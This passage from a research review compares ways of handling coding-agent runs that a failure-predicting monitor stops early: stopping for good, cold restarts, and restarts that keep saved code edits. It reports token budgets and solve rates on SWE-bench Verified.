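Srinivasan and colleagues replayed cold restarts in which the stopped run and its replacement shared one token limit. If the limit is 75,000 tokens and the monitor stops a run after 20,000, a replacement that needs 50,000 fits in the remainder, but one that needs 60,000 fails. They tried four limits and seven thresholds with all four combinations of model and scaffold, once with a monitor choosing which runs to restart and once with random choice. In 216 of the 224 settings, letting the original run continue solved more tasks or used fewer tokens, and did worse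 on neither measure. Seven settings were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting solved a tiny fraction more but used more tokens.

With a limit of 75,000 tokens, SWE-agent with a Qwen3.5 model solved 28.7% of tasks when runs were left to continue, using an average of 68,100 tokens per task. Restarting the half of runs that the monitor scored lowest solved 20.7% and used 69,900 tokens per task. Random restarts did about two points worse, but nearly all of that difference came from which tasks the monitor chose to restart. Only about 0.2 points came from choosing between attempts at the same task, so the difference is weak evidence that the monitor could spot bad runs.

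Bulut also found an advantage for continuing on math problems. In all nine cases compared at equal total tokens, a model solved the problem more often by continuing its own reasoning than by starting over. These cases came from one small model and had been selected because late continuations often succeeded, so they don't show that restarting never helps.

RestartSmart, the other half of Wang and colleagues' system, saves an agent's code edits but discards its conversation, including its reasoning. After an alarm, it lets the agent continue until five steps pass without an edit, to avoid saving a half-finished change. It then starts a new run of the same model with a fresh budget. The new agent can inspect, apply or ignore the saved edits, which its instructions describe as unverified work from a stopped attempt.

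The table shows what happened to the 194 Qwen3.6-27B runs that the monitor stopped at the 25% target. The counts are again calculated from the reported percentages. Without a monitor, the agent solved 66.6% of tasks.

| After the alarm | Failures turned into successes | Successes lost | Tasks solved | Tokens compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 0 of 114 | 80 of 80 | 50.6% | −49.0% |
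| Cold restart | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% | +18.2% |
| Restart with saved edits | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% | +43.8% |

The cold restart gained almost exactly as many solutions as it lost and used more tokens, much as Srinivasan and colleagues would expect. Restarting with saved edits rescued more failures, and it helped even more with false alarms, the runs that were stopped but would have succeeded. An agent that was nearly finished could apply its earlier changes and complete the job, so only seven of these 80 runs ended in failure. That number rose to 15 when RestartSmart saved the edits immediately instead of waiting for them to settle.

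This result holds despite the objection because it doesn't depend on the monitor telling good attempts from bad ones. A false alarm wastes tokens but usually doesn't lose the solution. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves suggest that saving edits is a better direction than restarting from scratch. The method gained 3 to 4 percentage points on two other models, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold.

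It also doesn't save money. The 26 additional solutions took as many extra tokens as about 219 ordinary runs, or more than eight runs per solution. At the stricter 10% target, the agent solved 69.8% of tasks and used 30.3% more tokens, a slightly higher number of extra tokens per additional solution.
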